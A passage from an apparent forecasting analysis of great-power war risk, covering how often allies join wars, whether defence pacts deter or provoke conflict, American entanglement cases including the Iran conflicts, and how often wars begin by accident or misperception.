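| Neighbouring great power without a pact, before 1945 | 33% |
| Neighbouring great power without a pact, after 1945 | 7% |

For a proportion, the Jeffreys prior adds half a case to each outcome, which turns one in four into 1.5 in 5, or 30 percent. With only four cases, the 95 percent range is wide, from about 3 to 72 percent. The other rows help narrow this range. A reasonable range for a great power whose ally has been attacked is 15 to 60 percent, with 30 percent as the starting point. For a neighbouring great power without a pact, 5 to 15 percent seems about right.

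Suppose there is a 10 percent chance, a number invented for illustration, that in the next ten years a great power will attack a state that another great power has promised to defend. If the second power has a 30 percent chance of joining the war, the chance of a great-power war by this route alone is 3 percent. Using the full range of 15 to 60 percent for joining, it is 1.5 to 6 percent. These figures can't be added to the earlier estimate of 6 to 18 percent, because that estimate already includes wars that began small and widened.

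The details of a particular war should move the estimate within the range, and sometimes outside it, such as whether the balance of power between the main opponents was changing before the war. Shirkey finds that a shift one standard deviation larger raises the chance that a neighbouring great power joins from 7 to 11 percent after 1945, and from 33 to 45 percent before it. He argues that wars that follow such shifts tend to have bigger aims, such as conquering territory or overthrowing a government, which threaten other states as well.

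The estimated chance that a great power will join a war should rise a little if another great power has already joined. In *Danger Beyond Dyads*, Corbetta and Dixon (2005) studied who took sides in military disputes between 1946 and 2001, and found that each earlier military intervention by a great power raised the odds of another by about 3 percent. An alliance roughly doubled the odds that states in general would take sides, but had no clear effect on great powers. Most of these interventions were diplomatic or economic, so the results are only weak evidence about who will fight, but they are a reason not to assume that a treaty determines what a great power will do.

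A forecaster should lower the estimate that a great power will join if its treaty makes only a vague promise to "act", especially if weapons and escorts could be enough to save the ally. The estimate should be higher if the great power has troops where the attack is likely to fall, because they might be under fire from the first day. If the war falls outside the treaty, the forecaster should start from the lower range for states without a pact. American obligations under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, for example, covered only communist aggression, so they didn't apply when India fought Pakistan in 1971.

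Political doubts about an ally justify modestly lowering the estimated chance that it will join a war. The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* describes concerns about American reliability that have sharpened under President Trump, partly because of talk of grand bargains with Russia and China over Ukraine and Taiwan. The reduction should be modest because similar doubts existed under earlier presidents, and a government's general statements are a poor guide to what it will do when an ally is under attack.

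The estimate should also change as the war goes on. In Shirkey's data, defence pacts make a state more likely to join in the first 30 days but not later, probably because the most reliable allies have joined by then. If an ally is still out after a month, its treaty is a much weaker reason to expect it to fight. The war can still spread, though, since 72 of the 99 interventions in the data came after the first 30 days.

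## Whether alliances make the outbreak of war more likely

A defence pact can bring a great power into a small war, but it can also keep that war from starting. Forecasters need to know the net effect, but political scientists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether alliances make war more or less likely.

### How a pact can prevent or cause a war

A government that expects to beat its neighbour may be deterred from attacking if it would also have to fight the neighbour's ally. This works only if the government knows about the pact and believes the ally would fight.

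An alliance can restrain the state it protects. The ally doesn't want to fight an unnecessary war, so it presses for calm and can threaten to withhold help. In November 2010 North Korea fired about 170 shells at the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong, and South Korea prepared a massive retaliation. *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises* (Hwang, 2025) recounts that the United States objected strongly and persuaded Seoul to moderate its response.

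Alliances can also have the opposite effect by emboldening a protected state, which may take more risks because its ally will bear part of the losses. If the ally then has to fight as a result, it has been entrapped. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay argue that emboldenment can also prevent wars, because an attacker may leave a state alone if an ally's support makes that state more willing to fight back.

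A new pact can provoke a rival by making its members stronger. The rival feels less safe and may arm, look for allies of its own, or launch a preventive war before the pact takes effect. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, surveyed wars from 1817 to 2007 and found little evidence that any began with such an attack. They explain this with a mathematical model in which the future allies can make concessions to the rival to prevent an attack while they are still forming the pact.

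Suppose a state and its rival are dividing something worth 100 a year for ten years, and the state is forming an alliance with a third (the numbers are invented). The rival expects 50 a year, or 500 in all, if it fights now, but only 30 a year once the alliance takes effect. If that takes one year, the rival would get only 100 + 9 × 30 = 370 even if the state gave it everything in that year, so it would do better to fight. If it takes five years, the state could offer 70 a year until then, giving the rival 5 × 70 + 5 × 30 = 500, as much as it expects from fighting.

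A deal is therefore still possible when a pact is weak or slow. A strong and fast pact rules out a deal but also gives the rival little time to attack. Benson and Smith's main example of a deal is German unification in 1990, when the Soviet Union accepted a united Germany in NATO in return for concessions that included large loans. A possible counterexample is mainland China's attack on the Nationalist-held offshore islands in 1954, which many scholars consider a failed attempt to block the treaty between the United States and Taiwan.

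The survey also stops before Russia's wars in Georgia and Ukraine, which some scholars blame partly on the prospect of those countries joining NATO. If they are right, the danger lies mostly in the period between the promise of a pact and the start of its protection. *The window before* (Benson and Smith, 2025) is also about this period. Old pacts, such as NATO's with Poland, passed that stage long ago.

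Chain-ganging happens when a state must follow its ally into war because the ally's defeat would endanger its own security. Such a state cannot restrain its ally by threatening to stand aside, because the threat is not believable. The usual example is Europe in 1914. The opposite problem is buck-passing, in which states avoid confronting a threat in the hope that others will, as the European powers did in the 1930s.

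The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* (2025) applies the idea of chain-ganging to the United States, but its examples mostly concern a different motive. In 1958 President Eisenhower sent 1,700 marines to Lebanon and ordered preparations to move nuclear weapons from Germany to the region. He acted because he feared that doing nothing would encourage adversaries and discourage other partners, not because he needed Lebanon to survive as an ally. A government can resist this fear more easily than a real threat to its survival, so chain-ganging in the strict sense is probably rarer for the United States than it was for the powers of 1914.

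### Do defence pacts deter?

Jesse Johnson and Ashley Leeds produced the best-known evidence that pacts deter aggression. Researchers in this field usually take every pair of states in every year, treat one as the possible attacker and the other as the target, and ask whether the first started a militarised dispute with the second. These disputes include threats and displays of force as well as fighting, and most never become wars.

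Johnson and Leeds used data from 1816 to 2001 and found that states with defence pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others, according to Rice University's release, *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011). Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?*, puts the reduction they found at 20 percent. Leeds concluded that a NATO commitment to Georgia should make war with Russia less likely.

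Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, divided the record into ten-year windows, noted whether a state formed an alliance in the fifth year, and compared how often it was in conflict before and after. According to Chicago Policy Review's summary, *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (2015), new alliances were associated with more disputes and more wars before 1945. From 1945 to 2000 they were associated with fewer disputes, but not with fewer wars.

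The two studies measure slightly different things. Johnson and Leeds compared targets with and without a pact, whereas Kenwick and colleagues looked at what happened around the time a state formed one. They could both be right if a new pact alarms rivals for a few years and then deters them for decades.

Leeds and Johnson (2017), in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, replied that their finding holds under many of the changes their critics made. They argued that the one change that does matter may suit a test of the "steps to war" theory, but not a test of deterrence. In that theory, alliances are one of several moves that make rivals more hostile to each other. They added that parts of the theory could be true even if pacts also deter.

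James Morrow tried to reconcile the two teams' findings in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*. He concluded from a formal model that both teams had included cases that can't help answer the question. His reanalysis of both datasets suggested that alliances provoke only when the two sides have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter when they do. China and Japan have such a history, and so do Russia and NATO's eastern members. If Morrow is right, the pacts most relevant to a great-power war are the kind that deters.

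Williams ran a simpler test on all pairs of states from 1816 to 2014 and found that having a defence pact had no statistically significant effect on a state's chance of being attacked or of attacking. Williams suspects the measure was too broad, because it counted any defence pact with a third state. Johnson and Leeds had left out secret pacts and those that wouldn't apply to the attacker in question. A treaty that covers only attacks by Germany, for example, should not deter Japan, so counting it would make deterrence look weaker than it is. Williams also cites a 2025 article by Seung-Whan Choi, *Do Alliances Deter War?*, as another attempt to settle the dispute, and expects more to follow.

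### The wording of the promise

Some of the conflicting results may come from grouping very different treaties together. Benson's *Unpacking Alliances* sorts 319 commitments made between 1816 and 2000 by their purpose and by what would oblige an ally to fight. The percentages below compare states with each kind of commitment to states with none. They refer to starting a dispute for the first two kinds and to becoming the target of one for the other three.

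| What the allies promise | Example | Number | Change in the chance of a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| To help force a change, without conditions | Germany and Italy, 1939 | 33 | +249% |
| To help force a change if the target refuses a stated demand | Britain and France, 1832 | 19 | No clear effect |
| To defend each other, if necessary by striking first | Britain and Poland, 1939 | 64 | +25% |
| To defend each other only if someone attacks | The most common kind | 139 | −18% |
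| To help, but with room to decide otherwise | United States and Taiwan, 1954 | 64 | No clear effect |

The risks behind these percentages are small. The yearly chance that one given state would start a dispute with another was 0.63 percent. An 18 percent reduction makes that 0.52 percent, and the 249 percent increase makes it 2.2 percent.

The 25 percent increase for pacts that allow a first strike may reflect their timing more than their effect. Britain and Poland signed theirs a week before Germany invaded Poland. Benson acknowledges that some of these treaties may have been last attempts to avert a war that was coming anyway.

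Deterrence was strongest for small states whose great-power protector had promised to respond to an attack. They were 39 percent less likely to face a violent dispute. This result looks like the best guide to American allies such as Japan, but many American treaties contain the "constitutional processes" clause found in the 1954 treaty with Taiwan. Benson classes such promises as uncertain and found that they had no clear effect.

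Military preparations may make up for vague treaty wording. A later study that Leeds worked on, described in Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015), found that states whose alliances required close military coordination in peacetime were 23 percent less likely to face a dispute than those whose alliances required little. The United States keeps troops in Japan and trains with Japanese forces, so their pact probably deters more than its wording alone would.

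Johnson and Wolford (2023), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, found that attackers challenged states with unreliable allies more often, but that those disputes were less likely to escalate. They studied disputes between 1816 and 2000 and treated an alliance as less reliable if an ally's military strength had recently changed a lot. They suggest that the target also doubts its ally and would rather make concessions than fight alone. If growing doubts about Washington raised the number of challenges by half and cut the chance of escalation by a third, the number of wars would stay the same.

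### Restraint during crises

Hwang tested whether allies hold each other back, using 792 cases of a state responding to a crisis between 1918 and 2016. In two versions of the model, a defence pact lowered the predicted chance of a military response by 11 to 12 percent, and having a great power as the ally lowered it by a further 13 to 21 percent.

The extra effect of a great-power ally is the less certain of the two. In Hwang's models that account for defence pacts, it appeared only after a correction for some states being more likely than others to get into crises. When Hwang split the data by period, the effect appeared only during the Cold War, when small states had little choice of protector and the superpowers therefore had more influence over them. Hwang suggests that rivalry between the United States and China could bring the effect back, but until there is evidence of that, a forecaster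 shouldn't assume that Washington can restrain an ally as well as it could during the Cold War.

### Why threatened states distort the statistics

States don't form alliances at random. Those in danger have the most reason to look for allies, so a simple comparison can make a useful pact look useless. Suppose there are 100 states in dangerous regions and 100 in safe ones. Without a pact, a dangerous region means a 4 percent chance of attack each year and a safe one means 1 percent. A pact halves either risk. If 80 of the threatened states and 20 of the safe ones have pacts, this is what a researcher would observe:

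| | Threatened states | Safe states | Expected attacks | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a pact | 80 at 2% | 20 at 0.5% | 1.7 | 1.7% |
| Without a pact | 20 at 4% | 80 at 1% | 1.6 | 1.6% |

The pacts seem to do nothing, or even slight harm, although they halve the danger for every state that has one.

The error can also make alliances look better at preventing war than they are. Campbell points out that a state may sign a pact against a powerful neighbour that never intended to attack. The peace that follows then looks like successful deterrence. Great powers may also prefer to promise help to states that are unlikely to need it, which would have the same effect.

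Researchers can adjust for distance, military strength and past disputes, but they have no good measure of a rival's intentions. Johnson and Leeds's results depend on such adjustments, as do Benson's. Kenwick and colleagues compared the same state before and after a new alliance, which removes some differences between states. But a government often signs a pact because its situation is getting worse, so the conflict that follows might have happened anyway. Kenwick and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved this problem and can't show that alliances caused the conflicts. Hwang corrects for which states enter crises, but not for why they had allies.

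Campbell tried to deal with the problem by using Johnson and Leeds's data to model the formation of pacts and the start of disputes together. This requires a factor that affects whether a state has allies but is otherwise unrelated to its risk of attack. Campbell used infant mortality, reasoning that governments under pressure to pay for public services look for allies so that they can spend less on defence. In this model, the estimated effect of a pact on the start of disputes was indistinguishable from zero.

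That result is weaker evidence against deterrence than it sounds. High infant mortality may also be a sign of a weak state that looks easy to attack, although Campbell adjusted for income, civil war and military strength. The estimate is also very imprecise. Campbell defines it as a difference in the probability of a dispute, and its 95 percent range runs from 5.3 percentage points lower to 1.6 points higher. In Benson's similar data, the yearly risk for a pair of states is about 0.6 percent, so a reduction of a fifth would be only about 0.1 percentage points, which is too small for Campbell's analysis to rule out.

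Judging from these studies, pacts are more likely to reduce disputes modestly than to increase them, at least when they are established and clearly apply to the attacker. The evidence that pacts reduce the number of wars is much weaker.

### Fewer wars, but possibly larger ones

Even a pact that deters can make a great-power war more likely. Suppose a small state has no protector, a great power has a 10 percent chance of attacking it in the next ten years, and another great power would have a 10 percent chance of joining the war. The chance of a great-power war over this state is then 1 percent.

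Now suppose the second great power signs a defence pact with the small state. If the pact deters attacks as well as the most effective kind in Benson's data, the chance of an attack falls by 39 percent, to 6.1 percent. But the chance that the protector joins rises to about 30 percent, a starting estimate suggested by past cases. The chance of a great-power war is then 1.8 percent, almost double the risk without the pact. The pact would have to prevent two-thirds of attacks to bring that risk back down to 1 percent.

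This calculation is probably too pessimistic about the strongest alliances. Benson's 39 percent is an average over many pacts, and an ally that is very likely to fight should deter more attacks than an average one. The Soviet Union never invaded a NATO member, but that could be because deterrence was nearly perfect or because Soviet leaders never wanted to invade, so we can't tell from the Cold War how much NATO contributed to the peace.

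The earlier range of 6 to 18 percent for the chance of a great-power war in the next ten years already reflects the average effect of alliances, so none of this is a reason to adjust it. Adjusting it makes sense only if the alliances change, for instance if the United States leaves NATO or promises to defend a state it hasn't protected before.

### American wars and American allies

Some researchers have examined wars case by case, because statistics on pairs of states can't show why a particular government went to war. Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined every American military conflict since 1948 to see how far formal alliance commitments had driven it. In 65 years, during which the United States had more than 60 allies, Beckley found only five apparent cases of entanglement. All five are disputable, because American leaders had other strong motives, limited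 their support or kept the conflict from escalating.

The RAND review by Priebe and colleagues has a different list: the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya, and two smaller conflicts in the Taiwan Strait.

| Conflict | Beckley: apparent entanglement | Priebe and colleagues: entanglement contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Korean War | No | Yes |
| Vietnam War | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan Strait | Two crises (1954 and 1995–96) | Two conflicts |
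| Bosnia | Yes | No |
| Kosovo | Yes | No |
| Libya | No | Yes |

The lists differ partly because their criteria differ. Priebe and colleagues included partners without a treaty, and counted concern for reputation or for a partner's interests as entanglement. Their list therefore includes the Korean War, which the United States entered without a defence pact with South Korea. The difference over Libya is harder to explain, because no treaty obliged the United States to act there or in Bosnia or Kosovo. Beckley evidently gave weight to pressure within NATO in Bosnia and Kosovo, and by that standard Libya looks like a borderline case.

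Beckley also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and another seven in which the United States broke a commitment, restrained an ally or did both. These counts are probably too low, because Beckley looked only at conflicts in which the United States took part and so left out crises that allies helped to end before American forces were involved. Beckley blames unwise American wars mostly on what the political scientist Richard Betts calls "self-entrapment", the habit of defining American interests too broadly and underestimating the cost of intervention.

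Even on the broader RAND list, entanglement contributed to only three American wars in about three-quarters of a century. One of them was the Korean War, which, if it counts as a great-power war, is the only one since 1945. One case is not enough to calculate a percentage, but it is a reason to treat entanglement as a danger in large wars too.

### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and the war of 2026

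In June 2025 Israel launched a surprise attack on Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States soon struck Iran as well. The Strategist attributes the American strikes to pressure from Israel and fear of damage to American alliances. It reports that the scholars Jonathan Kirshner and Daryl Press also thought Israel had dragged the United States into the conflict.

The other reading is that Washington acted for its own reasons. American presidents of both parties had opposed an Iranian nuclear weapon for decades, and Israel's attack may simply have made a strike easier. Beckley's general finding supports this reading, since he attributes most American wars fought beside allies to shared interests rather than alliance obligations.

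Applied strictly, Beckley's rule excludes this case because the United States and Israel have no formal military treaty. That seems too strict, since a close partnership without a treaty can create the same pressure to help, and Israel has a stronger claim on American support than many treaty allies. The case could count under the RAND rule, but only if concern for Israel or for America's reputation made a difference to the decision. If President Trump would have ordered the strikes anyway once Israel had weakened Iran's defences, Israel gave him an opportunity rather than entangling him.

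Entrapment would be even harder to show. Israel had its own reasons to attack, so proving that it attacked because it counted on American support would require evidence of what its leaders expected from Washington and what they would have done without that support.

The war on Iran that began in February 2026 is a weaker candidate. The United States and Israel fought it together from the beginning, whereas in 2025 Washington responded to a war that Israel had already started. On this reading the 2026 war was a war of choice, and Betts's term "self-entrapment" may describe it better. But a partner can also exert pressure before the fighting begins. Under the RAND rule, this war would count too if American leaders attacked because they expected Israel to attack anyway, or because they had come to see the Iranian threat as Israel did.

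The first conflict may also have contributed to the second. If Israel's attack drew the United States into fighting Iran in 2025, and that fighting made a second war more likely, then entanglement contributed to the 2026 war even if Washington freely chose to fight it. A list that codes each conflict separately would not show this connection.

The 2026 war also affected alliances elsewhere. *The Path Forward for Alliance Modernization and Redesigning the U.S.-South Korea Alliance*, from KEI, an American institute that studies Korea, lists the war's outbreak among the events that made reform of that alliance urgent.

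The rate of entanglement depends noticeably on whether we count the two Iran conflicts. The United States has had one such war every 26 years since 1948 if we count the three on the RAND list and assume no others since. Adding both Iran conflicts would make it one every 16 years. Neither conflict changes the number of great-power wars, since Iran is not a great power and no great power fought on its side.

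### Could the Baltic states draw NATO into a war?

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are the allies critics most often call reckless. These critics argue that NATO's protection lets the three countries take a harder line against Russia than they would dare to alone. President Trump made a similar point about Montenegro in 2018: "They may get aggressive, and congratulations, you're in World War III."

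In *Dangerous allies?*, Banka (2025) traced how Baltic leaders made decisions during periods of high tension with Russia, to test the charge that they act rashly. Banka deliberately chose episodes in which critics had made that charge, where evidence for it should have been easiest to find, but found that the Baltic governments had tried to avoid escalation. They have a strong reason to be careful, because Russia is far more powerful and any war would probably begin on their territory.

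Banka's study is good evidence that Baltic governments are not habitually reckless. But it covers few episodes, and even a reckless ally would rarely start a war, so the study can't show that the risk of entrapment is negligible. Beckley, whom Banka quotes, considers the Baltic states riskier than most American allies because they are strong enough to start a war but too weak to finish it alone.

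Banka uses the political scientist Tongfi Kim's definition of entrapment, which requires the ally to adopt a risky or offensive policy that the alliance agreement doesn't specify. If Russia attacked Estonia without provocation and the United States fought only because of its NATO commitment, that would be entanglement but not entrapment. Banka thinks the danger of entrapment is exaggerated but concedes that the danger of entanglement may have grown, as the United States has taken on more of the region's defence over the past two decades.

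A forecast of great-power war would count a war between Russia and the United States over Estonia regardless of who provoked it. Such a war could also begin without deliberate provocation, and Banka notes that scholars worry about a military accident in the skies over the Baltic. If an accident started the fighting, the alliance would help explain why the war spread but not why it began.

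## How often wars begin by accident or misperception

Estimates of the share of wars that begin by mistake range from zero to nearly three-quarters, mostly because researchers define "mistake" differently. Almost no historians think states have ever fought a war that nobody chose, but most agree that leaders often choose war because of false beliefs.

### Wars that nobody chose

Quackenbush argues that no war in history has been accidental in the strict sense that nobody decided to fight, even though theories of deterrence and bargaining still assume that such wars can happen.

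According to Pottinger and Turpin's *The Myth of Accidental Wars* (2024), the historian Geoffrey Blainey studied nearly every war from the seventeenth to the twentieth century and wrote that it was difficult to find an accidental one. Another historian, Michael Howard, wrote in *Causes of Wars* that he had yet to find any.

The CNAS article is slightly more cautious, calling such wars rare and arguing that leaders usually find ways to keep a clash from growing. Russia and Iran, for example, have shot down American drones but avoided aircraft with crews. Iran publicly threatened Israel nearly two weeks before its missile and drone attack of April 2024, giving Israel and its partners time to prepare. CNAS also notes that when Soviet and American pilots fought each other over Korea in the 1950s, both governments kept it secret, which spared them public pressure to escalate. Most of these methods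 take time, so they would help less in a crisis that lasted minutes.

Pottinger and Turpin go further and argue that a military mishap can be a pretext for war but not a cause. They point out that the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and that a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001. Both incidents killed people, but neither brought the two countries close to war. But two incidents are too few to prove much. Even if one such incident in ten led to war, there would be an 81 percent chance that neither of two incidents did.

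Counting only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths also makes it likely that a list will contain few or no accidental wars, however many clashes began by accident. It usually takes days or weeks of fighting to kill 1,000 soldiers, and by then both governments have had to decide whether to continue. A clash that they stop before then never reaches the list, and historians can attribute one that continues to a decision. This reasoning applies less to nuclear weapons because they could kill far more than 1,000 people before any government had time to make a decision.

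At least one more case counts if the definition is relaxed slightly to include wars that officers start without their government's approval. In September 1931 the Japanese army seized the Chinese city of Mukden, and then the rest of Manchuria, without authorisation from Tokyo. Blainey considered this a rare exception in modern times, but he didn't call it an accident because the officers knew what they were doing. A government worried about losing control of its forces would still want to count it.

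### Three wars between the United States and Native nations

In *Do Accidental Wars Happen?*, the political scientist Andrew Szarejko argues that three wars between the United States and Native nations show that war can begin by accident: the Black Hawk War of 1832, the Cayuse War, which began in 1847, and the Hualapai War, which began in 1865. The debate over accidental war had mostly ignored this part of history.

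The Black Hawk War is the best known of them. In April 1832 Black Hawk, a Sauk warrior, led more than 1,200 men, women and children across the Mississippi to live in Illinois again. On 14 May he tried to negotiate under a flag of truce, but an Illinois militia battalion fired on his party and the fighting began. Shaw Local's *Reflections last war here a small one but had near national impact* (2022) attributes the war to several misjudgements, including Black Hawk's belief that he could return and the militia commander's belief that his men could subdue even a small armed group.

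This war is a less clear example of one that nobody wanted. Shaw Local also blames the governor of Illinois, John Reynolds, who thought attacking Black Hawk would bring him an easy military and political victory. If that is right, the shooting at the truce party may have affected when the war began more than whether it did.

Szarejko's cases don't contradict the claim that none of the 95 interstate wars was accidental. As Sarkees explains, the Correlates of War project counts a war as interstate only if it is between recognised members of the state system, and it didn't treat Native nations as members. Szarejko chose the three wars as evidence that accidents can happen, so they can't be used to estimate how often accidents happen. They all come from a long series of conflicts, which Friedman (2014), in *Using Power Laws*, dates from 1776 to 1890.

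Conditions on the American frontier may also have made accidents more likely. Blainey observed that empires once let distant generals and admirals decide whether to fight, because messages to the capital took weeks or months. Governments now control their forces much more closely. Still, the three wars are a good reason to treat accidental war as rare rather than impossible.

### What zero cases out of 95 can prove

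Even if none of the 95 interstate wars on the Correlates of War list (version 4.0) was accidental, the underlying chance of a war starting by accident could still be above zero, just as an ordinary coin can land heads several times in a row.

If a share p of all wars is accidental, the chance that a list of 95 wars contains no accidental wars is (1 − p)^95. That chance is 38 percent if p is 1 percent and 5 percent if p is 3.1 percent. A list with no accidental wars would therefore be unlikely if the share were above about 3 percent, but it is compatible with any lower share. The Jeffreys prior gives a best estimate of 0.5 ÷ 96, or about 0.5 percent.

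An upper limit of 3 percent still allows for one accidental war about every 65 years, since the list has about one war every two years.

The calculation also assumes that every war had the same chance of being accidental, that the wars were independent and that historians would have recognised an accidental war. The last assumption is the most doubtful. The Correlates of War data do not record whether a war was accidental, so the count of zero comes from the judgement of scholars such as Blainey and Quackenbush. Leaders also have a motive to present a blunder as a decision. If historians recognise only half of all accidental wars, the limit doubles to about 6 percent. If they have overlooked exactly one among the 95, it rises to about 5 percent.

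The limit is much looser for great-power wars because there have been few of them. Suppose that 10 of the 95 wars were great-power wars and that none of the 10 was accidental. The true share of great-power wars that begin by accident could then be as high as 26 percent. Applying the 3 percent limit to great powers assumes that their wars begin in the same ways as wars between smaller states. On that assumption, accidents would account for at most 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points of the 6 to 18 percent chance of a great-power war in the next ten years.

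### Preemptive wars

Preemptive wars are worth counting separately because a false alarm is most likely to cause a war by prompting a first strike.

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the interstate wars since 1816 and counted only three as preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Reiter argues that such wars are rare because a state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose support abroad.

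If no later war qualifies as preemptive, the three cases make up about 3 percent of the current list of 95 wars. The share of wars that began preemptively is even lower, because China joined a war that was already under way. But great powers fought each other in two of the three cases, and they have done so in only a few wars. Preemption may therefore be a larger part of the risk of great-power war than 3 percent suggests, although this depends on whether the First World War was preemptive, which historians dispute.

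Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, gives a much higher figure, but for preemptive and preventive wars together. Lindley used an earlier version of the Correlates of War list, with 79 wars, and a related dataset that records which states wanted to change the existing order. Lindley counted a war as preemptive or preventive if a state that was content with that order attacked one that wanted to change it. This gives 19 to 33 percent of the 79 wars, depending on the coding rules, with a best estimate of 29 percent, or about 23 wars.

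Lindley acknowledges that the data can't separate preemptive wars from preventive ones, because they don't show how soon the attacker expected to be attacked. If Reiter is even roughly right, nearly all of Lindley's wars must be preventive. The method is also indirect, since a contented state may attack for reasons other than fear, and a state that wants change may strike first because it expects an attack.

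Lindley also found that the share of wars that were preemptive or preventive rose from 15–18 percent before 1900 to 30–39 percent after 1945. The number of such wars rose from about five or six to between seven and nine. Chance or a few coding decisions could explain a difference that small.

### The Arab-Israeli war of 1967

Nobody has produced an accepted count of inadvertent wars, meaning wars that result unintentionally from deliberate acts. Van Evera notes that some scholars think such wars never happen and others think they are common.

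In May 1967 the Soviet Union wrongly told Egypt that Israel was massing troops near Syria. Egypt moved its army into the Sinai Peninsula, told the United Nations peacekeepers there to leave and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 5 June Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground.

The historian Hal Brands rejects the view that Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, wanted a political victory and blundered into a war. He argues that Egyptian leaders were well aware of the danger when they took the steps that led to it. Brands also cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's finding that two countries tend to avoid war when neither really wants it.

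Brands is right that Egypt knew it was taking a risk, but the war may still have been inadvertent. A leader can know that an act might cause war and think it probably won't. Most people would call the war inadvertent if Nasser put its chance at 10 percent, but hardly anyone would if he put it at 60 percent. His actual estimate, if he had one, is unknown.

The case for calling the war preemptive is also weaker than textbooks suggest. Menachem Begin, who was in the Israeli cabinet when it decided to attack, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai didn't prove that Nasser was about to strike. Israel had other reasons to fight, including the blockade and the fear that waiting would weaken its position. The war could have been inadvertent for Egypt and preemptive, preventive or both for Israel. If it doesn't count as preemptive, Reiter's list of preemptive wars shrinks by a third.

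### The Seven Years' War

The war between Britain and France that began in 1756 is too early for the Correlates of War list, but it may be the better example of an inadvertent war. In Van Evera's chronology, it grew out of a dispute over who owned the Ohio Valley, which the treaty that ended the previous war in 1748 had not settled. In 1752 and 1753 the French destroyed a British trading post there and built two forts. In May 1754 Virginian troops under George Washington ambushed 36 French soldiers with orders to warn the British to leave, and killed ten.

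Britain then sent two battalions and France answered with six, and each deployment created a new reason to hurry. The French thought they had to get their troops across the Atlantic before a war began and the British navy blocked the crossing. They removed the guns from a third of their battle fleet so the ships could carry soldiers, which gave Britain a brief chance to destroy them. In June 1755 a British admiral tried to intercept the ships but captured only two of the eighteen.

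Each government expected that standing firm would make the other back down. Both were also reluctant to negotiate, partly because they thought offering to talk would look weak, so neither discovered how badly it had misread the other. British leaders tried but failed to confine the fighting to North America.

The main argument against calling the war inadvertent is that nearly two years passed between Washington's ambush and the outbreak of war in May 1756, which gave both governments enough time to see where they were heading. France's decision to send troops fits the definition fairly well, because France expected Britain to let them through. Britain's attack on a third of the French fleet fits it less well, since it is hard to believe that British ministers thought the attack carried little risk of war.

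This crisis became less accidental as it went on. A researcher who classifies the war by the events of 1754 will probably call it a blunder, while one who looks at June 1755 will call it a gamble. This may be why scholars can agree on the facts of a war and still disagree on whether to count it as accidental.

### Wars that the initiator failed to win

The loosest definition counts every war in which misperception played a large part. Researchers can't directly observe what dozens of past governments believed, so Lindley and Schildkraut's *Is War Rational?* uses the war's outcome as a proxy. It assumes that states start wars intending to win, and counts the decision to start a war as well calculated if the initiator won and as the result of miscalculation or misperception if it lost.

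They applied this to the same 79 wars. The percentages below average two datasets that sometimes disagree about who won.

| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |
| All wars | 79 | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Lindley and Schildkraut conclude that misperception now dominates decisions for war. They cite a 67 percent loss rate for initiators since 1945, but this counts draws and unclear results as losses. Initiators clearly lost only 9 of the 23 wars.

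The results also depend on who counts as the initiator. Two of the datasets differ on the initiator in 22 of the 79 wars. One counts the state that took the first military action of any kind as the initiator, which makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. Lindley and Schildkraut mostly avoided this problem by choosing the state that wanted to change the existing order. With other combinations of codings, initiators won between 46 and 62 percent of all wars.

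The decline in initiators' victories looks real, since it appears under every coding that Lindley and Schildkraut tried. In the Correlates of War project's own record of outcomes, initiators won 25 of 32 wars up to 1900 and only 8 of 23 after 1945. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

### Does losing show that the initiator misjudged?

A government that starts a war can judge its chances correctly and still lose. Suppose, for illustration, that it values a territory at 100 and the losses from fighting at 20, whether it wins or not. Attacking is worthwhile on average if the chance of victory is above 20 percent. Governments that correctly put their chance at 33 percent would therefore attack, and two-thirds of them would fail. This matches the record since 1945 without assuming any misperception.

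A government can also misjudge its chances and win. Suppose 100 governments each start a war believing they have a 60 percent chance of victory. Fifty are right, and the other fifty have only a 30 percent chance. The first group loses 20 wars and the second loses 35. Counting defeats as misjudgements gives a total of 55, which happens to be close to the true number, 50. But it misclassifies 35 of the 100 wars, because 20 of the losers had judged their chances correctly and 15 of the winners had not.

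Lindley and Schildkraut accept that luck decides some wars, but argue that it shouldn't favour either side and so can't explain why initiators win less often than they used to. This is a good defence of using the trend as evidence of misjudgement, but the share of wars that initiators lose still can't be treated as the share they misjudged, because even luck that favours neither side makes some good decisions fail.

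The trend could also have causes other than worse judgement. Lindley's later study found that states starting preemptive or preventive wars had, in total, less than half the power of the states they attacked, while other initiators had at least twice the power of their targets. If such wars became more common after 1945, more initiators would have been weak states that expected a hard fight but feared that waiting would be worse. Initiators might then have lost more often even if their judgement was no worse than before.

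A state can also gain from starting a war it doesn't win. Many historians think that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, attacked Israel in 1973 knowing that he couldn't defeat it. He hoped the war would produce enough international pressure to recover the territory Egypt had lost in 1967, and Egypt did later regain Sinai by treaty. Lindley and Schildkraut answer that Sadat would have preferred to win outright, which is no doubt true but doesn't make his decision a misjudgement.

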